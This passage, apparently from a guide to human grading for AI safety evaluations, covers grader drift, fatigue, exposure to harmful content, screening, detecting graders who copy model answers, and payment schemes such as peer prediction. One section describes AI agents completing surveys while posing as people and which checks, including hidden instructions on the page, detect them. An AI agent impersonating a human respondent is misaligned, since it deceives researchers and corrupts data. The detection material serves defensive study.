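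Safety graders rarely learn whether a label was right, except on gold questions that reveal the answer. An evaluator who gives no feedback should therefore watch for graders widening what they count as harmful, and one who gives feedback on mostly safe gold questions should watch for graders missing harmful outputs. None of these experiments asked people to grade AI outputs. The ethics proposals come closest, but they averaged only 25 words each.

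### Order and first impressions

What a grader has just seen affects what she reports next. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesion images, found that the frequency of disease and the feedback in one block of images influenced decisions in the next block.

Evaluators can create such blocks unintentionally. In the earlier sampling example, 41 per cent of the outputs that the autograder flagged were unsafe, but only 0.24 per cent of those it passed. A grader who reads only passed outputs is working in the conditions that produce misses. If she reads the recommended 173 flagged and 327 passed outputs in one shuffled queue, about 14 per cent will be unsafe. Mixing adds no grading work, but it may make her more likely to flag safe outputs from the passed group, where each false flag counts as 29 unsafe outputs in the estimate.

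Random order spreads the drift in a grader's standard evenly over the models, though it doesn't stop the drift. If the grader in the example at the start of this section had read both models' outputs in a shuffled order, she would have flagged about 10.4 per cent of each. Both failure rates would still be too high, but neither model would look worse. Each grader should get a different order, so that the same outputs don't always come at the end of a shift.

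An earlier verdict can also anchor a grader's judgment, as the autograder's did for some graders in the DeepMind study. An evaluator who wants a second opinion should therefore hide the first one, and any automated score, from the second grader.

### Seeding and recalibration

Several obvious remedies for missed targets have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people slow down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. This remedy also increased false alarms. Breaks also failed to stop the category from widening when Levari and colleagues offered the students one after every 24 proposals.

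Spreading known targets through the work has also helped. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people searching for a letter T among Ls missed fewer targets when the researchers mixed in known ones and gave feedback on them. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the known targets were of that kind. Seeding a queue with examples of hate speech may therefore do little to help a grader spot dangerous chemistry.

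Epping and colleagues ran the most relevant test on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. They divided 290 users into four groups. One image in three was a gold question with feedback, and in every group 20 per cent of the other images showed cancerous cells. Cancerous cells appeared in 20 per cent of the gold questions for half the users and in 50 per cent for the other half. Users who saw the 50 per cent mix missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

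The researchers also asked half the users for a probability instead of a yes or no. They corrected each person's probabilities using that person's answers to the gold questions, averaged nine people's answers, and corrected the average again. Each correction has the form

log[q / (1 − q)] = α log[p / (1 − p)] + β,

where p is the original probability, q is the corrected one, and the gold questions determine α and β. If α and β are both 1, an average of 0.30 becomes 0.54, and the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". With 20 per cent cancerous gold questions, majority votes on yes-or-no answers missed 28 per cent of cancerous cells. The corrected probabilities missed about 9 per cent, with false alarms on only about 3 per cent of healthy cells.

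The second correction was essential because the first pulled uncertain answers towards "healthy", so individuals missed about 60 per cent when it was used alone. An evaluator can correct a shared threshold in this way without changing anyone's behaviour if she has enough gold questions of the right kinds. However, cell images take seconds to judge, and 20 per cent is a high failure rate for many safety evaluations.

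Researchers have also tried to change motivation. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but a target's frequency still affected performance more than its reward did. Others have given false feedback, telling people they missed targets that were never there. This lowers the threshold for reporting a target, but it deceives the graders, and honest seeded examples can serve the same purpose.

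### Assigning work by fatigue

An evaluator who knew how tired each grader was could account for tiredness in the expected-utility rule. In the earlier worked example, where a miss costs 20, a crowd grader's label on an output with a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe had a net gain of 0.36. If tiredness cut the grader's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.65, the net gain would fall to 0.06, and below a sensitivity of 0.62 it would be negative.

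In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a recommender that works on this principle. It is for active learning, in which annotators label the examples where the predictions of the model being trained are least certain.

1. The recommender notes which labels the model is hesitating between.
2. It looks up each grader's past accuracy, both overall and on those labels.
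3. It adjusts that accuracy for mood. Each point above or below the grader's usual mood, on a scale of 1 to 10, adds or removes 6 per cent.
4. It subtracts for fatigue. A grader reaches the first level of fatigue after 50 labels in the current and previous work periods, and another level after every 20 more. Each level removes 2 per cent of accuracy in one version and 4 per cent in the other.
5. It combines the results into a score and gives the example to the grader with the highest one.

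When each level of fatigue removed 2 per cent, the full recommender obtained 37 per cent more correct labels than a version that used only past accuracy. When each level removed 4 per cent, it obtained 42 per cent more. The models trained on those labels improved by only 2.5 and 3.7 per cent, respectively.

All the graders were simulated. Mortágua found no measurements of how fatigue affects labelling and chose the 2 and 4 per cent figures as plausible values. The simulation used the same rule to tire the graders that the recommender used to predict their fatigue, so the recommender was bound to do well. The experiment shows how much such a system could gain if its assumptions were true.

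A simple cap on labels per grader might have achieved much of the same gain, though Mortágua did not test this. Each simulated work period had 204 labels and 30 available graders. If the best nine had shared the work equally, none would have reached 50 labels in two periods, so nobody would have tired. An evaluator without good data on fatigue should probably start with a cap and shuffled work, then use gold questions to check whether accuracy falls late in a shift. If it does, she can estimate separate error rates for fresh and tired graders.

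### The cost to graders

Content moderators, who decide what social media companies remove, do the work most similar to safety grading. A typical commercial moderator reviews hundreds of items a day for low pay, with seconds for each decision and constant exposure to objectionable material. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't establish how many moderators were harmed, or how much exposure was enough to harm them. Safety graders mostly read text and may have more time, so their risk could be lower. Red-teamers, who try to provoke unsafe outputs, also have to think up harmful requests.

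Methods that make grading more efficient often increase graders' exposure to harmful content. In the earlier example, 2.3 per cent of outputs are unsafe, so a person who grades 500 at random reads about 12 unsafe ones. With the most precise split between flagged and passed outputs, she reads about 72, and if she grades everything the autograder flagged, she reads 207. Seeding gold questions in the proportions of the balanced DiagnosUs groups would add 125 unsafe outputs to the random sample's 12.

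The evaluator can include exposure in the assignment problem. Let eᵢ be the expected severity of output i, based on the autograder's score and the category of harm, and let Eⱼ be the most that grader j should face in a day. The added constraint is

Σᵢ eᵢxᵢⱼ ≤ Eⱼ.

A limit on hours alone would not do this, because an hour of flagged outputs can contain many times as much harmful material as an hour of random ones. The experiments above offer no basis for choosing a particular Eⱼ, so the evaluator should set it cautiously, let graders lower it or decline whole categories, and check on their wellbeing as well as their accuracy. Someone else must grade the outputs that a grader declines, which may be difficult to arrange for a specialist panel of, say, three chemists.

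## Recruiting graders and checking who is answering

An evaluator can recruit graders by posting the task on an open crowd platform, paying a vendor, approaching domain experts directly, or using her own colleagues. In each case, she needs to know whether the graders can do the work and whether they are doing it themselves or asking an AI model.

### Four sources of graders

On an open platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, anyone who meets the evaluator's conditions can take the task, usually after reading a page of instructions. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI assistants support human agency, 468 Prolific workers graded 900 responses. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.320 between a single worker and the average of the others, compared with 0.583 between the model o3 and the workers' average. The researchers read the cases where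 o3 and the workers disagreed and tended to agree with o3.

Crowd workers can also differ systematically from experts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), agreement (alpha) between the median crowd score for a summary and expert scores was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, and below zero for consistency and fluency. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 measures. Neither task was about safety, but graders who were equally generous when judging harm would miss a lot of it. Open platforms are also poorly suited to grading dangerous outputs, since any worker could copy them.

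Managed vendors recruit and supervise graders for their clients. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a writer hired by the vendor Mercor. An AI interviewed her about her CV, and she then had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Nobody told her whose model she was working on. Her second project, judging chatbot conversations for tone and how well they followed instructions, began with an online briefing 45 minutes after the offer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the wider workforce as including laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Vendors advertise these credentials, but clients learn more by testing graders themselves. Clients should also ask how much training graders get, because AWU-CWA and TechEquity's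 report on US data workers, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, includes complaints about inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics.

Contractors may see very private material. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of them to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate possible replies. They don't see usernames, and a model tries to remove personal details first, but OpenAI accepts that some get through. The instructions tell contractors to skip any task that raises a safety concern, so safety evaluators using this workforce would need to change that rule, or the outputs they most want graded would be skipped.

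Evaluators usually approach domain experts individually, and can clear a few of them to read hazardous outputs. The word "expert" covers a wide range of qualifications. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), the experts were three postgraduate students of language processing, a suitable choice for that task but not for a virology evaluation. *Thomson* (2026) recommends testing draft guidelines before experts see them, having experts label independently before any discussion, and then reconciling only selected disagreements.

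Colleagues and local students are the easiest graders to train in person, and an employer can show staff confidential outputs. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), graders decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Local students were right 80.8 per cent of the time and crowd workers about 69 per cent, although only the crowd workers were native English speakers. This was one small comparison on a grammatical task. Staff who grade safety evaluations may want their employer's model to do well, which is another reason to hide which model wrote each output.

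### Screening step by step

Most projects start with eligibility filters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) admitted Prolific workers in the United States or Britain who spoke English as a first language, had some college education, and had an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. Filters like these are easy to apply, but some depend on what people say about themselves. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowd workers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for those who did not. The researchers suspect that Prolific's question did not make clear that they wanted linguists.

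Approval rates are not very informative either, because researchers approve almost everything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined the records of 408 Prolific workers and found an approval rate of 99.7 per cent for ordinary submissions.

The next step is a qualification test, preferably on the same kind of work. Short tests let many weak graders through. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, a grader who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of passing, but one who is right 70 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 40, those chances are 99 per cent and 8 per cent.

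The evaluator should include plenty of unsafe outputs in the qualifying test and set separate pass marks for sensitivity and specificity, so that nobody can pass by calling everything safe.

A test that everyone passes does not help a recruiter choose between candidates. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research papers, all 32 annotators passed a 100-question test with scores of 95 to 98 per cent. When pairs of them then coded the papers, they agreed on the main category 89.8 per cent of the time. Two people who were each right 97 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would agree at least 94 per cent of the time, so coding the papers was probably harder than the test.

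**Trial tasks** show how candidates handle the real material and let the evaluator correct misunderstandings early. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) had graders judge how native-sounding AI replies were in 47 language varieties. The researchers looked for native speakers from the right regions, screened more than 1,000 people, and gave them test outputs before real ones. One or two trained experts per language gave feedback and supplied reference labels. In the five languages that had a pilot, the share of label pairs within one point of each other on a five-point scale rose from 75 to 84 per cent, though agreement in Italian fell. The team had also rewritten the prompts and guidelines since the pilot, so the screening may account for only part of the rise.

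The last step is **checking and removal during the work**. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments on Bangladesh's July uprising, used 2 per cent of the outputs as gold questions, which have known answers. When a grader's agreement with those answers fell too low, the researchers paused and retrained the grader, required a new qualification test, and had doubtful batches labelled again.

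At that rate, a grader who labels 1,000 outputs sees only 20 gold questions. Suppose the evaluator pauses anyone who gets five or more wrong. She would catch about three-quarters of graders whose accuracy had fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, and wrongly pause about 4 per cent of those still at 90 per cent. By then each failing grader would have added 1,000 labels to the data, so relabelling those outputs is as important as removing the grader.

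### When strict screening narrows the range of views

A screening test that uses the majority's answers as its key can raise agreement among graders without making any of them more accurate. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants judge harm by one standard and 30 by a stricter one, and the standards give different verdicts on three outputs in ten. If nobody makes mistakes, two applicants chosen at random agree on 87 per cent of outputs. The evaluator sets a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight, and the standards differ on three of the questions. All 30 of the stricter applicants score seven and fail. The remaining graders agree on every output, but the evaluation can no longer detect outputs that only the stricter standard counts as harmful.

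*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, argues that high agreement scores require removing dissenting graders or labels, but better instructions can also raise agreement, as they probably did for Whitehouse and colleagues. Test questions do risk excluding dissenting graders when the answers come from a majority vote. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four test questions on which earlier graders had agreed very closely. Such questions can catch people who have not understood the task without excluding those who differ on borderline cases, though they reveal little about skill on hard outputs.

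An evaluator who wants graders' own views of harm should screen only for attention and comprehension, and compare the people who failed with those who passed to check whether the screening has eliminated a particular group of people.

### Graders who consult a model

A grader who asks an AI model for the answer can make an evaluation look better than it is. Suppose an autograder agrees with human graders on 80 per cent of outputs when they do their own grading. If a fifth of the graders secretly copy its verdicts, the measured agreement rises to 84 per cent. The copied labels also repeat the autograder's mistakes, which the human graders were supposed to catch.

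Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. Participants on both platforms needed an approval rate above 98 per cent. The survey software recorded typing, copying and pasting. Participants were flagged if they copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8 per cent of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

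The researchers had no independent proof of who had used AI. Their flag could catch someone who wrote an answer in another program and pasted it in, or miss someone who retyped a model's answer. Still, the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, and 40.8 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. The Prolific figure is less certain because it represents only four people.

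Sehgal and colleagues had more direct evidence. They matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories against 712,930 Prolific submissions and found AI help in 1 per cent of the submissions. About 68 per cent of the workers had used AI help at least once, but 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The true rate on Prolific could be higher or lower, because the study covered only regular ChatGPT users and did not count other AI services.

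Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI. An approval filter therefore won't remove heavy AI users. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, as safety labels usually do. Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not check these kinds of response.

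Researchers often rely on weak signals of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of those, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were, if anything, slower, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. Only 67 per cent of the suspected users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others, even though leading chatbots got it right. The suspected users may have used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest.

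Blocking paste does not reliably stop graders from using AI. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5 per cent of participants of using AI, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI reduced the number flagged from four in 50 to none, though that could be chance. The evaluator should at least state a rule on AI use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let its 424 fact-checkers use AI tools to look things up, but not as their only basis for an answer. A complete ban is safer for labels meant to check an autograder.

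Hiring graders through a vendor or as contractors doesn't remove the risk that they will cheat with AI. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, citing the news site 404 Media, says that OpenAI's own raters did so.

### Agents posing as people

AI agents can also complete whole tasks with no person involved, and estimates of how often this happens conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and put the share of agents at 11 to 16 per cent on Mechanical Turk and 1 per cent or less on the others. Most of the respondents it flagged as agents behaved more like scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built its detector, which it has not let outsiders examine. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent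 responding across online survey platforms*, between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to detect AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. The online figures probably overstate the number of agents, because careless people may also fail such tests online.

The Prolific-funded study found that differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than agents did. Platforms that recruit their own members did better than those that resell access to other companies' panels, and were cheaper per usable answer. That result doesn't depend on the secret detector, although Prolific also stands to benefit from it.

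*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different checks detect agents. The researchers gave a survey about attitudes to AI to 3,242 people on Prolific, then had nine agent systems complete it 40 times each, for 360 runs. They told each agent to play a person of a given age and sex. The shares below combine the results for all nine systems.

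| Check | Runs caught | Systems caught every time |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible box that only software would tick | 59% | 1 |
| Instruction hidden in a clipped part of the page | 56% | 5 |
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visit looks | 34% | 2 |
| Record of attempts to paste | 22% | 2 |
| Question about a fake optical illusion | 14% | 0 |
| Asking whether the respondent used AI | 6% | 0 |
| Cloudflare's detector of automated traffic | 0% | 0 |

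No single check caught every system, but the hidden instruction, reCAPTCHA and the paste record would together have caught all 360 runs. Evaluators should not expect that to last, because this combination was chosen after the results were known and agent designers can adapt. Checks also flag people, as in Xu and Malkin's study, where 31 per cent of participants copied or pasted something at least once. A single paste is therefore a reason to look closer, but not to refuse payment.

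Written answers separated agents from people much better than timing or ratings did. A safety label gives the evaluator no text to analyse, so she could ask graders to explain a random share of their labels in a sentence or two. Cost is unlikely to deter cheats from using an agent. Three of the systems ran on a home computer for only the cost of electricity, and two others cost about five US cents per survey, while the human participants received £0.75.

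Platforms also check identity. CloudResearch says it requires a government document and a matching selfie, and Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes bank-grade identity checks and more than 50 pre-screening checks. These checks make it harder to open many false accounts, but a verified person can still have a model do the work.

### Scoring what a grader adds to a model

The evaluator can check the labels themselves for signs that graders copied them from a model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) scores each grader by how much her labels have in common with other graders' labels beyond what a model's labels would explain. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answers to use this method. For flag-or-pass labels, it works as follows.

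1. The evaluator has a model label the outputs, and sorts them into those it flagged and those it passed.
2. She takes an output that the grader labelled and picks another person who labelled it. If their labels match, the grader gains a point.
3. She takes a different output from the same group that the other person labelled. If the grader's label on the original output matches the other person's label on this one, the grader loses a point.
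4. She repeats this over many outputs, averages the result within each group, and weights the groups by size.

Suppose half of the outputs that the model flagged are truly unsafe. Two careful graders who are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 82 per cent of these outputs. Their labels on two different outputs match half the time, so each grader scores 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Two graders who copy the model's answers flag every one of these outputs. They agree 100 per cent of the time, so an ordinary agreement statistic would rate them above the careful graders. But their labels on different outputs also match 100 per cent of the time, so they score zero.

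If both graders have sensitivity s and specificity t, and a share p of the group is unsafe, the expected score is

2p(1 − p)(s + t − 1)².

When p is 0.01, the careful graders' score falls from 0.32 to 0.013, which is hard to tell from zero. An evaluator looking for rare failures should therefore apply the method to outputs on which the model and people often differ, rather than to a random sample that is nearly all safe.

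Zhang and colleagues tested the method on existing human labels, replacing some workers with simulated cheats who copied a model, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured the chance that a real worker would score higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the cheats copied GPT-4, the method reached 0.91 for toxic comments and 0.85 for choices between AI replies, compared with 0.85 and 0.68 for the Dawid–Skene algorithm. Dawid–Skene was often better when no cheats copied a model, but it did worse as copying became more common.

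The evaluator has to use a model similar to the one the cheats use. Otherwise, the cheats' labels can share patterns that the evaluator's model does not explain, and they earn points for those patterns. The method can also fail to catch someone who mixes her own opinion with the model's. Some honest workers scored below the average cheat, and a grader with a minority view of harm would tend to score low because fewer people's labels match hers. A low score is therefore a reason to check a grader's work on gold questions, not to dismiss her.

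### What published work discloses

Readers often cannot tell how carefully researchers chose their graders. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details after finding that it matched an agreed set of answers about as well as human readers matched one another.

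| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited graders | 90.4% |
| Graders' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of outputs labelled | 86.0% |
| Guidelines available to readers | 34.1% |
| Graders' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Graders' training | 18.7% |

Papers often leave out details such as pay. One study found that papers that used people to evaluate models were more likely to omit recruitment, training, pay and quality checks than papers that used them to build datasets. Reporting improved over the period studied, but with no clear jump after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. The study included only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human labelling, so it may overstate how much the field as a whole discloses, and it did not examine safety evaluations separately.

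Readers cannot judge the grading if a report leaves out details about the graders, though the omission does not show that the work was careless. "Trained experts" could describe three virologists or three students who read a page of instructions. An evaluator can make this clear in a few lines by stating where she found her graders, how many applied, how many passed each stage of screening, what training they received, and what rule she set on their use of AI. She should also report how many graders she removed after grading began and whether including their labels changes the failure rate.

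## Paying graders

How an evaluator pays graders affects how long they spend on each output and whether they report what they really think. She can pay by the label, by the hour, for accuracy, or for agreement with other graders.

### Piece rates and hourly pay

Suppose a grader earns $0.50 per label. If she reads carefully, she labels 30 outputs an hour, gets 90 per cent right and earns $15. If she skims, she labels 60, gets 80 per cent right and earns $30. She would still earn more by skimming if she were paid only for correct labels, because she would produce 48 an hour instead of 27.

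The evaluator would have to deduct about $1.67 for each mistake to make careful reading pay as well as skimming. The grader would then earn $10 an hour either way. This assumes the evaluator catches every mistake. If she checks one label in ten, the deduction has to be ten times as large, and a careful grader could lose more than an hour's pay for a single error.

A flat payment for a whole job also rewards speed. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each received a $75 gift card for about six hours of labelling models' answers. They produced 10,800 labels in total, so each student labelled an answer about every six seconds. The students agreed closely with one another, and checking an answer against a known solution can be quick. But a safety grader working at that pace could read only about 25 words of each output and would miss most of a long one. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation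 for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) required graders to spend at least 30 seconds on each item. Such a minimum prevents the fastest skimming, though a grader can leave the page open and do something else.

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but a careless grader earns as much as a careful one. Employers who worry about slow work may set time limits, which bring back the pressure to rush. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for their 2025 report. More than half of those with an estimated time for each task said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately.

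### Gold questions with a bonus

An evaluator can reward care directly by paying a bonus to graders who do well on gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a principal–agent model, which economists use when one party pays another for effort it cannot observe.

1. The company announces a base payment, a bonus and a pass mark.
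2. The grader chooses how much effort to make, weighing the expected pay against the effort.
3. The company estimates her effort from her answers to n gold questions, and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark.

In the simplest case, each gold question gives a score equal to the grader's effort θ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the pass mark is τ and the bonus is W, a little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate

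W √(n/2π) e^(−n(θ − τ)²/2).

The gain from extra effort follows a bell curve centred on the pass mark, so it is large for a grader near the mark and almost zero for one far above it. A grader keeps working harder until the gain no longer justifies the extra effort, and stops a little above the mark.

With more gold questions, a grader's score varies less by chance, so she can pass with a smaller margin and has less reason to work hard. The company can keep her at the effort it wants only by moving the pass mark closer to the score she would expect at that effort. With n gold questions, her margin then shrinks to about √(log n / n), which is √(log n) standard errors. The chance that she makes the intended effort and still fails by bad luck therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

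Suppose a grader's bonus is about 2.5 times the cost to her of one more unit of effort. She fails 3.6 per cent of the time with 25 gold questions and 1.6 per cent with 100. If her effort and the pass mark had stayed the same, 100 questions would have cut her chance of failing to 0.02 per cent. Graders dislike the risk of losing a bonus they have earned, so the company has to offer them more to take the job.

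Liu and colleagues also consider paying a grader in proportion to her results on the gold questions. The company's loss from not seeing her effort then falls faster, in proportion to 1/n, but the company has less control over how hard she works.

The model assumes that the answers to the gold questions are certain. Suppose graders earn the bonus by choosing the expected answer to both of two questions, each with two possible answers. If careful graders choose the expected answer 98 per cent of the time, they earn the bonus 96 per cent of the time, while someone guessing earns it 25 per cent of the time. If the careful graders' rate falls to 60 per cent, they earn the bonus only 36 per cent of the time, and it depends mostly on luck.

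Gold questions must also look like the ordinary ones, or graders can save their effort for the questions that affect their pay. Liu and colleagues choose gold questions by taking the pairs of responses on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences for more than 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of pairs. These pairs are probably easy, so a grader in a safety evaluation could earn the bonus and still miss subtle failures.

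In their experiment, 90 people on Prolific chose the safer of two AI responses in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the others. For the rest, each gold question had a note identifying it as an attention check and stating which response to choose.

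| Gold questions | Accuracy on other pairs, passed | Accuracy on other pairs, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told graders the answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good graders from poor ones slightly better, but with 45 people in each group and seven other pairs per person, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers offered everyone the bonus, so the experiment also cannot show whether it made anyone work harder.

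When few outputs have answers known for certain, an evaluator could instead test whether a grader gives an output the same label when she sees it again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose basing bonuses on this self-consistency. The test would not catch a grader who gives every output the same label without reading it.

### Paying for agreement

An evaluator without an answer key might pay a grader whenever her label matches another grader's. This discourages her from flagging rare failures. In the earlier example, 4 per cent of outputs are unsafe and each grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. When a grader thinks an output is unsafe, a second grader has only a 41 per cent chance of flagging it, so she is more likely to earn the payment by passing it. If she passes everything without reading, she matches the second grader 91.6 per cent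 of the time, compared with 90.2 per cent if she reads and answers honestly.

Agreement pay also penalises graders with minority views. Suppose 30 of 100 graders apply a stricter standard than the rest, and an output is harmful only by that standard. A strict grader will match a randomly chosen colleague 29 per cent of the time if she flags the output and 71 per cent of the time if she passes it. At ten cents a match, she loses about four cents on each such output by answering honestly. The recorded labels could therefore be nearly unanimous even though almost a third of the graders disagree with them.

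### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to make honest labels pay best when nobody knows the right answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, in which a grader's label on an output earns a point if it matches a colleague's label on that output and loses a point if it matches the colleague's label on a different output. The earlier method for catching graders who copy a model uses the same comparison.

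A grader who passes everything now scores zero on average, because she matches her colleague equally often on both outputs. An honest grader in the example scores 0.055. When she thinks an output is unsafe, she gains 0.33 points on average by flagging it and loses 0.33 by passing it.

A grader can also earn points for reporting a minority view. If 29 per cent of her colleagues would flag an output and they flag 8.4 per cent of outputs overall, she earns 0.21 of a point for flagging it. But if only 5 per cent would flag it, she loses points for an honest flag.

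This version assumes that graders' labels tend to agree more on the same output than on different ones. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies payments that don't need this assumption. These payments average zero when two graders' labels are unrelated, and neither grader can raise the average by distorting her labels. For flag-or-pass labels, it proves that if the number of outputs is fixed, both graders must label at least four. With four or five, only one payment rule works, apart from rescaling the payments.

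In that rule's simplest form, the evaluator divides four outputs into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both graders flag the same output and pass the other, −1 if each grader flags only one output but they flag different ones, and 0 otherwise. The payment is the product of the two scores. With the graders in the example, it would be nonzero for only about one in every 235 sets of four outputs. When failures are rare, graders would therefore see very little connection between how carefully they grade and how much they are paid.

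Under most of these rules, honest grading earns the most on average, which is not enough if graders care about something other than their average pay. One such rule, the peer truth serum, pays more for matching on a rarer label. In the example, a match on "unsafe" would pay about 12 units and a match on "safe" about 1.1. Honest grading earns an average of 1.36 per output, and flagging everything as unsafe earns 1. But a grader who flags everything gets the large payment on 8.4 per cent of outputs, compared with 3.5 per cent for an honest grader. A grader whose bonus depended on getting a large payment would do better to flag everything.

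One remedy is to turn each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that honest grading gives the best chance. This makes each grader's pay depend more on luck. For flag-or-pass labels, Zhang and colleagues also propose setting the number of flags in advance and randomly changing a grader's surplus labels when calculating her score, so that she gains nothing by reporting the common label too often.

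A more basic problem is that graders can coordinate on something other than safety. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) notes that features such as length and formatting take almost no effort to see. Suppose everyone flags the longest fifth of outputs. Their labels would always match on the same output and would match 68 per cent of the time on different outputs, so each grader would score 0.32 (1 − 0.68), nearly six times as much as an honest grader. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule based only on graders' reports can guarantee that honesty always earns everyone the most, unless the designer already knows how their labels are related.

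*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. The workers soon settled on false reports that paid more than true ones, and a group on fixed pay reported more truthfully. But the game made coordination unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. In other studies, researchers simply told people that honest answers would earn them the most, and this often made answers more truthful. But an evaluator who tells graders this without being sure it is true may be deceiving them.

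Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random share of labels against a trusted grader's. Graders are paid for agreement on the checked labels and a fixed amount for the rest. Honest grading can then be a grader's best choice whatever the other graders do. They prove that this takes fewer trusted labels than combining peer prediction with checks, under conditions met by the main peer-prediction rules they examined. A safety evaluator who can afford a specialist to grade some of the outputs therefore has little reason to base pay on peer prediction.

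### Whether higher pay improves accuracy

Bonuses can improve the quality of work, though the clearest evidence comes from proofreading, not from judging AI outputs. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base of $0.50 to proofread articles containing 20 planted spelling errors. Some could earn a $1 bonus by finding 75 per cent of the errors that others had found, and they spotted 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. Workers guaranteed the extra dollar also found 1.3 more, but the conditional bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it.

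Fear of losing the base payment also seemed to motivate workers. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one error, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors than without the promise. Ordinary crowd work may therefore already include an implicit bonus for accuracy, because workers expect clients to reject poor work.

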